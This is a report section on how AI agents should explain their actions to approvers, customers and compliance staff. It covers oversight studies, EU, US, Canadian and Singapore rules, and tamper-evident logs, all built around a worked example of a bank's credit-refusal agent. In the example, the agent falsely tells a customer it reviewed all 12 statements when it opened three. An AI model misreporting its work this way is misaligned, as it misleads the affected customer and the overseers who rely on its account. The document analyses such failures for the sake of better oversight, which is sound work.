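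### What an approval request should show

An approval request explains an action before the agent takes it, while a person can still stop it. A request such as "The agent wants to send a decision. Allow?" gives a member of staff no basis for choosing. A better request for approval of the bank's refusal would contain the following.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Decline the higher limit, with the full message to the customer |
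| Grounds | Debt payments are 45% of income; the limit is 40% |
| Doubtful evidence | The debts come from a record dated 2 May 2026 |
| Evidence not examined | Nine of the customer's 12 statements |
| What would change the result | Without the $310 loan, payments are 35% of income |
| Choices | Send the refusal, open the other statements or refer the case to a colleague |

Fixed rules can fill in the rows about evidence, as they can the required items in a summary, and ordinary code can compute the 35%. The request must include the full message because it contains the false claim about the 12 statements.

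The bank should also keep a copy of the approval request. *Agent Flight Recorder* stores the prompt that the approver saw, the approver's identity and the time. It records the proposed action separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can tell whether the agent did what the person approved. Without a copy of the prompt, the bank might blame an employee for approving a refusal when the screen never showed how old the bureau's record was.

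### Approval by habit

People who receive many requests tend to stop examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

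| | Dangerous commands caught (of 1,053) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89% |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did not get worse with time.

The comparison calls for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it gives no matching figure for harmless commands that the check blocked. The decline during a session is still good evidence of habit. The check looks for destructive or unauthorised commands, so it would probably not block a credit refusal based on an old record.

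Users do examine some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Plans may need correcting more often, but they are also rarer and easier to relate to the user's goal. This suggests that the bank should ask for approval once, at the refusal, rather than at each of the eight steps.

People can check an agent's work carefully and still miss a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, therefore measures separately how thorough participants thought they had been, what they did to check the agent's work, and whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. A staff member could read every line of the bank's request, including "2 May 2026", without realising that the customer might have repaid a debt since then, so the request should state that the record is seven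 months old and may be out of date.

### Seeing a problem and correcting it

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied how the form of supervision affects whether problems arise and whether people correct them. They had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

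The choice of strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action became visible, these strategies did not improve participants' success at intervening as much. No strategy was rated best by participants on every measure. Interviews and comments suggested that intervention depended partly on whether participants recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

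The result on correction is probably the less certain of the two. Participants could correct only the problematic actions that occurred, so a strategy that prevents most of them leaves few cases for measuring intervention. The sample of 48 people is also modest for four strategies. But the finding agrees with the evidence from coding, where people also missed visible problems. For the bank, a plan that includes "open the latest three statements" gives staff a chance to object before step 4. If they miss the problem in the plan, a live display of the later steps may not help them much.

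### When a late explanation is enough

One view is that a live explanation is worth its delay only before an irreversible action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly argues that logging and later checks are enough for low-risk steps, but that irreversible ones need a preview or confirmation. The evidence on habituation supports this, since each unnecessary request makes people less likely to examine the next one.

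The opposing view is that an explanation after the event is no safeguard, because the harm has already happened. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists timely intervention as one of four components of effective oversight. But it also treats setting limits before the work begins, live monitoring and later auditing as necessary, and identifies weaknesses in each.

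Late explanations still protect people when a mistake can be undone or could be repeated. If the bank learns on Monday that its agent relied on an old record, it can correct the refusal, change the agent's instructions and search the lineage for other customers with the same problem. But if an agent has sent money to a fraudster, explaining the transfer will not recover the money.

The bank should also pause before a reversible decision if an error is unlikely to be noticed afterwards. It could reverse its refusal the next day, but only if someone noticed the mistake. A customer who reads that the agent reviewed all 12 statements has little reason to appeal, so the mistake may never be corrected.

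It can do this without asking staff to watch every run. Suppose the agent handles 500 requests a day. If staff had to approve every step, they would face 4,000 decisions a day and would soon approve them without reading. If fixed checks held only the refusals that relied on old records or unopened files, and these made up 4% of requests, staff would have 20 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 3 hours 20 minutes, and ten minutes is long enough to open nine statements and find the repayment in July.

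## What end users need

An end user may be the person who delegates a task to an agent or someone the result affects. A person who asks an agent to find the cheapest train ticket is both. The bank delegated its work to an agent, but the refusal affects a customer who did not choose to use the agent and cannot see its trace.

Both want to know whether they can rely on the result, what the agent assumed and what they can change, but they need different answers.

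| Question | Person who delegates the task | Person affected by the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can I rely on the result? | Whether the agent did the work well enough to use | Whether the agent had the right facts about them |
| What did the agent assume? | How it settled points that the request left open | Which records about them it treated as current |
| What can I change? | The instructions, or a step that the agent can repeat | A wrong fact, and the decision itself if someone reviews it |

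The bank's customer knows that the loan has been repaid, but the agent lacks this information. A good explanation would prompt the customer to provide it. Most of the research concerns people who delegate tasks or take advice from a chatbot, so it applies only indirectly to someone a bank has refused.

### People checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. It shows users its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

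The researchers began with the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. Even so, many final results were wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log's list of three added items, although the cart contained only two of them.

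Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One decided to trust the agent even after seeing that it had not used the aquarium's official website.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with citations that linked to screenshots. A checklist gave the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership would not bring guests. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was right.

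| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The differences are less impressive than they look. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the checklist may have done best because its errors were easier to find. Participants also spent about a third longer on the checklist.

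A better-controlled comparison followed, with 12 new participants. Each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with a new one, which added requirements, assumptions and highlights linked to the trace. The researchers balanced which tasks appeared in which display. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average with the new display − average with the old display) / standard deviation

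The standard deviation measures how much the results vary. A correction reduces g slightly when the sample is small. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
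| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants found errors 41 seconds faster, and times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives the standardized value of −0.65. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no time saved. The interval for participants' confidence only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because each person contributed several verdicts.

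The new display improved accuracy slightly but did not help participants catch more errors. The paper's averages imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Correct verdicts rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 only because participants rejected two fewer right answers. With the new display, they were also more confident about the errors they missed.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

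In the comparison of the three shorter displays, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Logical steps are a good reason to trust the plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still give a wrong answer because it read the wrong page or guessed a price. Participants missed the most errors with the flowchart, possibly because it emphasised the overall process most.

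A flowchart of the agent's steps would not be detailed enough to reveal the flaws in the bank's refusal. It would show the agent fetching the policy, opening statements, calling a credit bureau and computing a ratio, as a careful loan officer would.

People also judge an agent's process by comparing it with what they would have done. A mismatch makes them suspicious, but a match can stop them from thinking of sources that both they and the agent overlooked. Visible evidence can have a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of, and some did not look at every screenshot.

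The checklist could also be wrong, because the researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own trace. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a green tick, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. At the bank, such a checklist could show a green tick beside "Review all 12 statements" even if the agent had not reviewed them all. The bank should take the ticks from the log, as it should the required items in a summary.

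People who read a model's reasoning can also overestimate how useful plans are. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. With step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples. When the text set out a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet slightly more participants preferred the plan format (26%) than the step-by-step text (22%).

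The formats also differed in length and wording, which may explain part of the gap. The examples averaged about four steps, so this result is compatible with the trouble people had with Magentic-UI's long display, because a reader can check four concrete steps but not a hundred. For end users, a few steps with the actual figures and dates are probably better than a full trace or an outline.

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted to know which sources the agent had ignored, what it had failed to find and which other choices it could have made. Several praised the list of assumptions. People who delegate a task often leave details open or change their minds. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. A list of assumptions lets users judge the result by their own standards, which they cannot do if the agent reports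 only success or failure.

### Visible reasoning and deference

Many chatbots show some "thinking" before they answer. This can impress users even if it has nothing to do with how the chatbot produced the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people discussed a habit and a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Two of the three groups first saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds. The panel only stated the chatbot's values, emphasising either emotional support or expertise. The chatbot had the same instructions for generating advice in all three groups.

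People who saw the expert version rated the chatbot's understanding and trustworthiness at 71.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 61.7 among those who saw no thinking. The supportive version raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. Some participants found the supportive version fake or patronising. The study measured impressions and did not test whether people followed bad advice.

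In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured the decisions people made about an AI model's answers. They put 25 high-school graduates in each of five groups. Each person judged the model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four of which the model had got wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
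|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this for one-sided arguments but not for full reasoning, which led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against, but only about seven more judgements in 100 were correct than with no explanation.

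Participants' opinions of the full reasoning provide better evidence of persuasion. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). Feeling that they understood the model was therefore a poor sign that its answer was right.

The experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) is closer to the bank customer's situation, because the participants had information that the AI lacked. The 752 participants predicted hiring decisions from ratings of candidates. In the second half, they also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit and were told that the AI did not have it. They made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice.

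| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when participants knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 percentage points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 percentage points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 percentage points |

The effects are small, but the sample was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Brief reasoning raised agreement almost as much as long reasoning, so shortening an explanation may not prevent deference. A fluent account of the 45% could lead the bank's customer to assume the bank is right. The effect might be weaker for a customer who wants the higher limit and can see that the calculation includes a repaid loan, but only if the message mentions the loan.

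In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that words such as "thinking" and "reasoning" make a system look capable of judgement, and that people defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all.

That recommendation goes too far. It rests on a conceptual argument, not an experiment. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants judged answers more accurately with every type of explanation than with none. A bank that gave no reasons would also leave its customer with nothing to dispute. The argument is stronger against first-person accounts of deliberation than against facts the customer can check, such as the date of a record.

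Explanations do not always change what people do. In an experiment with about 200 people, Sun found that explanations had no effect on confidence or self-reported reliance. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that participants looked at the explanations, but seeing them did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. *PaperTrail* (2026) linked an AI model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants said they trusted the model less but did not rely on it significantly less. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, but these results are a reason for the bank to measure whether customers find mistakes, not just whether they like or trust an explanation.

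### Thinking in private without telling the user

An agent can also reason at length and still leave the user uninformed. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents that had to write private notes before each step. In one example, a simulated customer wants to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop can cancel only whole orders. An agent without private notes explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. The agent with private notes lists the details it needs to confirm but doesn't mention the rule in its message to the customer, who confirms the cancellation without knowing that it covers the whole order.

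Private notes lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of five models and three task sets. To test whether missing information caused the failures, the researchers compared each of 214 failed runs with a successful run of the same task. They added the missing information to the agent's message just before the customer's last decision, then let the run continue. This corrected the agent's first change to an order or booking in 11.7% of the cases where that change was wrong, compared with 6.1% when they lengthened the message without adding the information. The share of runs that ended successfully was nearly the same, at 20.3% with the information and 19.0% with only a longer message. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

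A simple instruction to disclose relevant information helped more, raising the success rate of agents with private notes from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models are old, and another language model played the customer, so the gains might differ for current agents and real people.

Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of information that a user may need before making a decision. The bank could use these as a checklist for its message.

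| Kind of information | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Correction of a false belief | The agent did not read all 12 statements |
| Options | The customer can report a mistake or ask for a review |
| Constraints | Debt payments may not exceed 40% of income |
| Consequences | The card limit stays the same |
| Information that the agent looked up | The debts include a $310 loan from a record dated 2 May 2026 |

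The failed runs most often lacked corrections and constraints. The bank's original message stated the 40% limit, but it created a false belief about the statements instead of correcting one. If the agent had noted only privately that the bureau's record was old, the customer still would not have known.

### Letting users choose their explanations

Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose when they see explanations and which kinds they see. They distinguish explanations of what an agent did, what it is uncertain about, and how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements. The last kind matters when users treat agreement between agents as confirmation, because the agents may all have relied on the same source.

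The main argument for letting users choose how much explanation they see is that too much overwhelms them and too little leaves them unable to supervise the agent, while the right amount depends on the task and the stakes. Preferences also differ: when participants in the Magentic-UI studies ranked the original display and the three shorter ones, at least one participant ranked each display first and at least one ranked it last. Jang and Sundar cite research in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they could set the tone and length of a chatbot's answers. This research supports choice as a way to please users, but it does not show that they would choose explanations that reveal errors.

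Some evidence suggests that users might not prefer the explanation format that best helps them judge how far to trust an answer. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with diagrams in an experiment with 204 people. For verbal problems, diagrams helped people match their trust to the quality of the answer, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying. For visual problems, people found diagrams more engaging and helpful, even though diagrams made their trust match the quality of the answer less well.

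A more serious objection is that people may not ask for an explanation when they most need one, because they have no reason to suspect a problem. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted a chatbot's answers without checking, and some asked the chatbot to check its own claims. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Many of them may have had little at stake, so the figure does not prove that they trusted the summary, but it suggests that few people will open an optional explanation.

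A bank customer who reads that the agent reviewed all 12 statements would have no reason to ask for more detail. The bank should therefore always include any fact that could give the customer a reason to challenge the decision. The customer can then choose whether to see more, such as the full calculation or the credit bureau's record. Letting users choose how much to see is safer when they are staff who delegate similar tasks every day and have learned where the agent goes wrong.

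### The refusal, rewritten for the customer

Whatever the law requires the bank to disclose, a useful message to the customer could read as follows.

> We have declined your request for a higher card limit because your debt payments are $1,395 a month, which is 45% of your estimated income of $3,100. Our limit is 40%. The payments include $310 a month for a loan listed in a credit bureau record dated 2 May 2026, which is seven months old and may be out of date. An AI system handled your request and opened your statements for September, October and November 2026, but not the nine earlier ones. If you have repaid the loan, your payments are 35% of your income, which is within our limit. If you reply with the date you repaid it, a member of staff will check your statements and review the decision. You can also tell us if your income or any other debt is wrong.

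The message leaves out most of the eight steps and all of the agent's reasoning. It gives the deciding ratio and also the loan behind it, because a customer can recognise a repaid loan more easily than a wrong percentage. Like a good approval request, it includes a note that the record may be out of date.

A false claim would gain customers nothing, because staff would check it against the statements. The bank therefore need not worry that customers could use the 35% figure to work out what to claim. It already holds the July statement, so it should not ask the customer to prove the repayment.

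The sentence about the nine unopened statements is honest but awkward for the bank, because a customer could reasonably ask why nobody opened them before refusing the request. The best response is for the bank to open them before deciding, in which case this customer would be approved. The message is for refusals where some doubt remains after the bank has made the checks it can.

The bank should also test the new message before relying on it. It could ask volunteers to imagine that they had repaid the $310 loan in July, show some the original message and others the new one, and count how many in each group object to the refusal. It should repeat the test with volunteers who imagine that they still owe the money, because a message that made everyone object would not help staff find the mistakes.

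## What compliance staff need

Compliance staff have to convince people who may not trust the bank. A regulator, a court or the customer's lawyer may ask, possibly years later, what the agent decided, on what basis, under whose authority and within what limits. The rewritten message to the customer answers the first two questions, but it doesn't identify who allowed the agent to refuse customers without a colleague's approval, or any rules that restricted those refusals.

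### Records and testimony

A person or program makes a record while an event happens, usually by a fixed routine. Testimony is a participant's account of the event, so its value depends on the participant's reliability. The agent's self-report is testimony, while the log entry for step 4 is a record, because the bank's software writes it regardless of what explanation the model later generates.

A saved copy of the agent's closing message proves that the bank told the customer it had reviewed 12 statements, which matters in a complaint, but it doesn't prove that anyone reviewed them. The agent's written reasoning dates from the run itself, but it also proves only that the model wrote those words. A log-based summary is a second program's account of the run, and its value depends on how well its claims link to the log.

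Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that an agent's explanation is worth very little in a dispute, because the other side first wants to see who authorised the action and within what limits. Neely points to a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow as a good example. The agent had permission to process refunds under $25, and software outside the model allowed an $18 refund and blocked a $40 one, regardless of what the model had concluded.

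To prevent its mistake, the bank would have needed a limit on evidence, such as a hold on refusals that rely on old records. A limit on amounts would not have worked, because a refusal pays out no money. Neely also thinks a chat log is enough until an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. That test is too narrow, because the law closely regulates credit refusals, which do not clearly fit any of the three.

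### Logging under the EU AI Act

If the bank serves customers in the European Union, the EU's AI Act probably classes its agent as high-risk, because Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that built its own agent on a vendor's model would probably be both.

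Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Act's current wording. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 21 lets authorities request access to them. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system enters service. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for logs kept by deployers. Banks must store the logs with the documents that EU financial services law requires them to keep, so that law may require a longer period.

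None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in service by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may be hard to apply to agents, because vendors often replace models and the amended article leaves unclear whether a new model version counts as a significant change. The bank's record of model versions could therefore help determine which rules apply.

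The Act also leaves open how much a log must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system on the market and supervising its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention written reasoning or protection against tampering. The better reading is that the log should include the result of a call to the bureau, because otherwise nobody could tell from the log that the agent had used old data. A bank could still argue that an entry showing a successful call is enough, which is roughly what common logging software records by default.

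*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the article when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or weak oversight. This is a fair account of the failures, and staff who approve refusals by habit would be an example, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law. Article 12 expressly requires logs for biometric systems to identify the people who verified a result, which suggests that lawmakers considered such a requirement and did not extend it to credit.

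Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It does not mention the age of data, but a regulator could argue that a seven-month-old record is not relevant to what a customer owes today.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision relies on the output of a system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused card limit might not have a significant enough effect.

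Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the logging duties and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It is unclear whether a bank customer can rely on it before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also covers almost the whole Act, not just the logging duties. A bank could use either point to reject a request. The customer could reply that lawmakers listed exactly which sections they were postponing and left Article 86 out.

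The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely provides it for fully automated refusals, so Article 86 matters most when an employee makes the decision based on an agent's output.

### The GDPR and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A bank may make such a decision if, for example, a contract requires it or the customer has explicitly consented. The customer can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

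In the leading case on that phrase, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an operator refused a customer known as CK a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. An expert appointed to help enforce that decision thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year.

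The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) focused on what CK could understand. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Providing only an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company might instead describe how different data would have changed the result, as the bank does when it tells the customer that debt payments would be 35% of income without the $310 loan. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

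Under the ruling, the bank agent's original message seems inadequate. The agent gave no source for the 45%, and by claiming to have reviewed 12 statements it described a procedure it did not apply. The full trace would be accurate but, like an algorithm, probably not concise or intelligible enough for a customer. A summary that names the loan, the bureau's record and the three statements the agent opened is much more likely to be adequate.

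The case concerned a credit score, so the ruling does not settle whether an agent has "used" data that it merely read. Everything in an agent's context may influence its decision. The bank could therefore list the sources that the agent read and state separately which figures entered the calculation.

Having an employee approve each refusal may not keep the bank outside Article 22 if the employee confirms whatever the agent proposes. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A court might reason similarly about an agent's recommendation.

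In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the Article 22 change as a weakening and reports that a draft compromise between member states had dropped it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, treats refusing a customer's request for a higher credit limit as an adverse action. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the customer. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the customer how to request them. It cannot simply refer to its internal standards or to a failure to reach a qualifying score.

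The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A bank that copied its agent's stated reason into the notice would take a risk, since that reason might not match what drove the decision. Although the notice can be short, the bank needs the trace and the lineage to know that it is accurate.

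The lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months. For a refusal on 2 December 2026, that means until 2 January 2029. The duty clearly covers the bureau's record and the three statements the agent opened. It is less clear that it covers the list of 12 statements, and the agent did not use the other nine. The lender could therefore comply and still discard the evidence of which statements its agent did not open.

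A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies because the refusal relied on a credit bureau's report. The bank must name the bureau and tell the customer of their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Checking the report could lead the customer to the repaid loan even if the reason in the notice did not mention it.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the notice duty applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank should check the status of any circular before citing it. The duty does not depend on the circulars, because Regulation B and its official commentary are still in effect.

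### Supervisory guidance in Canada and Singapore

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has a risk management guideline, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. It requires institutions to list their models, including AI systems, rate them for risk, and document and monitor them throughout their use. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The supervisor wants evidence about the system as a whole, so even a perfect file on one refusal would not satisfy the guideline. Traces from many runs could help provide that evidence.

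Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to keep people accountable for it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, consulted in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines that also cover agents.

The EU's Digital Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies. The list only helps define which systems an assessment body is competent to assess, and adds no logging or explanation duty for agents. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law allow people and companies to be held accountable for tasks they give to agents.

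### Which form of explanation satisfies each rule

The table gives the most natural reading of each text, which a court or regulator could reject.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Summary | Steps | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logs) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Not enough | Required, but the level of detail is open | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies, but its reach before December 2027 is open | Enough if it covers the AI's role and the main elements | Not required | Not required |
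| GDPR, Article 15 | Applies | Enough if it describes the data and procedure actually used | Probably too hard to understand alone | Helps to identify the data; open whether reading counts as use |
| Regulation B | Applies | Enough for the notice if the reasons are specific and accurate | Not required in the notice | The lender must keep the information it used |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Applies from 1 May 2027 | Not enough | Useful for monitoring | Useful for checking data sources |
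| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Not enough to show that limits worked | Useful | Useful |

A customer is usually entitled to a summary, while a regulator may want the records behind it. The bank should derive both from the same log, because a summary based on the agent's self-report would contradict the log about the 12 statements.

### Tamper-evident logs

The log is better evidence than the agent's message, but the bank controls it. A customer's lawyer could suspect that someone changed the date of the bureau's record after the complaint arrived. A tamper-evident log is designed to expose such a change. Each entry stores a hash of the entry before it, and the software computes each new hash from the new content and the previous hash:

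hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Opened three statements | 7c1e | a93f |
| 5 | Received bureau record dated 2 May 2026 | a93f | 51d8 |
| 6 | Estimated income at $3,100 a month | 51d8 | e02b |

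If someone changes the date in entry 5 to 2 November 2026, the entry's hash changes, perhaps to b7c4. Entry 6 still contains the old hash, 51d8, so anyone who checks the chain finds the break. Deleting entry 5 or swapping it with another entry also breaks the chain.

A bank that controls the whole log could get around this by recomputing every hash after the altered entry. It therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it cannot influence, such as an outside timestamping service. To hide a change after that, it would have to find different content with the same hash, which is not feasible with a modern hash function. The outside copy protects only the entries made before it, so a bank that sends a hash once a day could still rewrite that day's entries before sending it.

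An intact chain proves that nobody has edited the entries since the outside party received the hash, but not that the entries were true or that the log is complete. The bank's log would pass the check with the repaid loan in entry 5 and the false claim about 12 statements in entry 8, because the software stored both exactly as it received them. The chain would also be intact if the software had never recorded the contents of the bureau's record, or if an employee had changed the decision in another system.

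Permanent records can also conflict with duties to delete personal data. The bank can put only hashes of the contents in the chain and store the contents elsewhere. It can then delete a customer's statements without breaking the chain, although nobody could read them from the log afterwards.

### The compliance file

For each refusal, the bank can collect the relevant records in one file. The file for this customer would contain the following.

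| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | The version fetched at step 2, with the 40% limit |
| Agent | The model version, bank-model-2026-10-14, with the instructions and tool definitions in use that day |
| Authority | The manager who allowed the agent to refuse requests, and the date and limits of that permission |
| Inputs | Bureau record dated 2 May 2026; statements for September, October and November 2026; list of all 12 statements |
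| Steps | All eight steps with times, calls and results, and the outside copy of the hash |
| Approval | None: the agent sent the refusal without human review |
| Notice | The exact message sent, including the false sentence about 12 statements |
| Later events | Any complaint, the July statement showing the repayment and the corrected decision |

Software should fill in most of these items from the log, because a file written by the agent would be another of its own accounts of what it did. The authority item has to come from the bank's management records, because the log shows what the agent did but not whether anyone had the authority to allow it.

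The entry "None" under approval matters because a blank field could mean either that nobody reviewed the refusal or that nobody recorded the review. If someone does review refusals, their name alone is weak evidence of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisation chart. They should instead be able to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where difficult cases go. The file should also include the bank's copy of the approval request.

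A bank needs a file this detailed to show that a correct refusal was correct. It might still object that such a file mainly helps its opponents, since this one documents every fault in the refusal and a thinner one would omit some of them.

### Whether "debt too high relative to income" is an adequate reason

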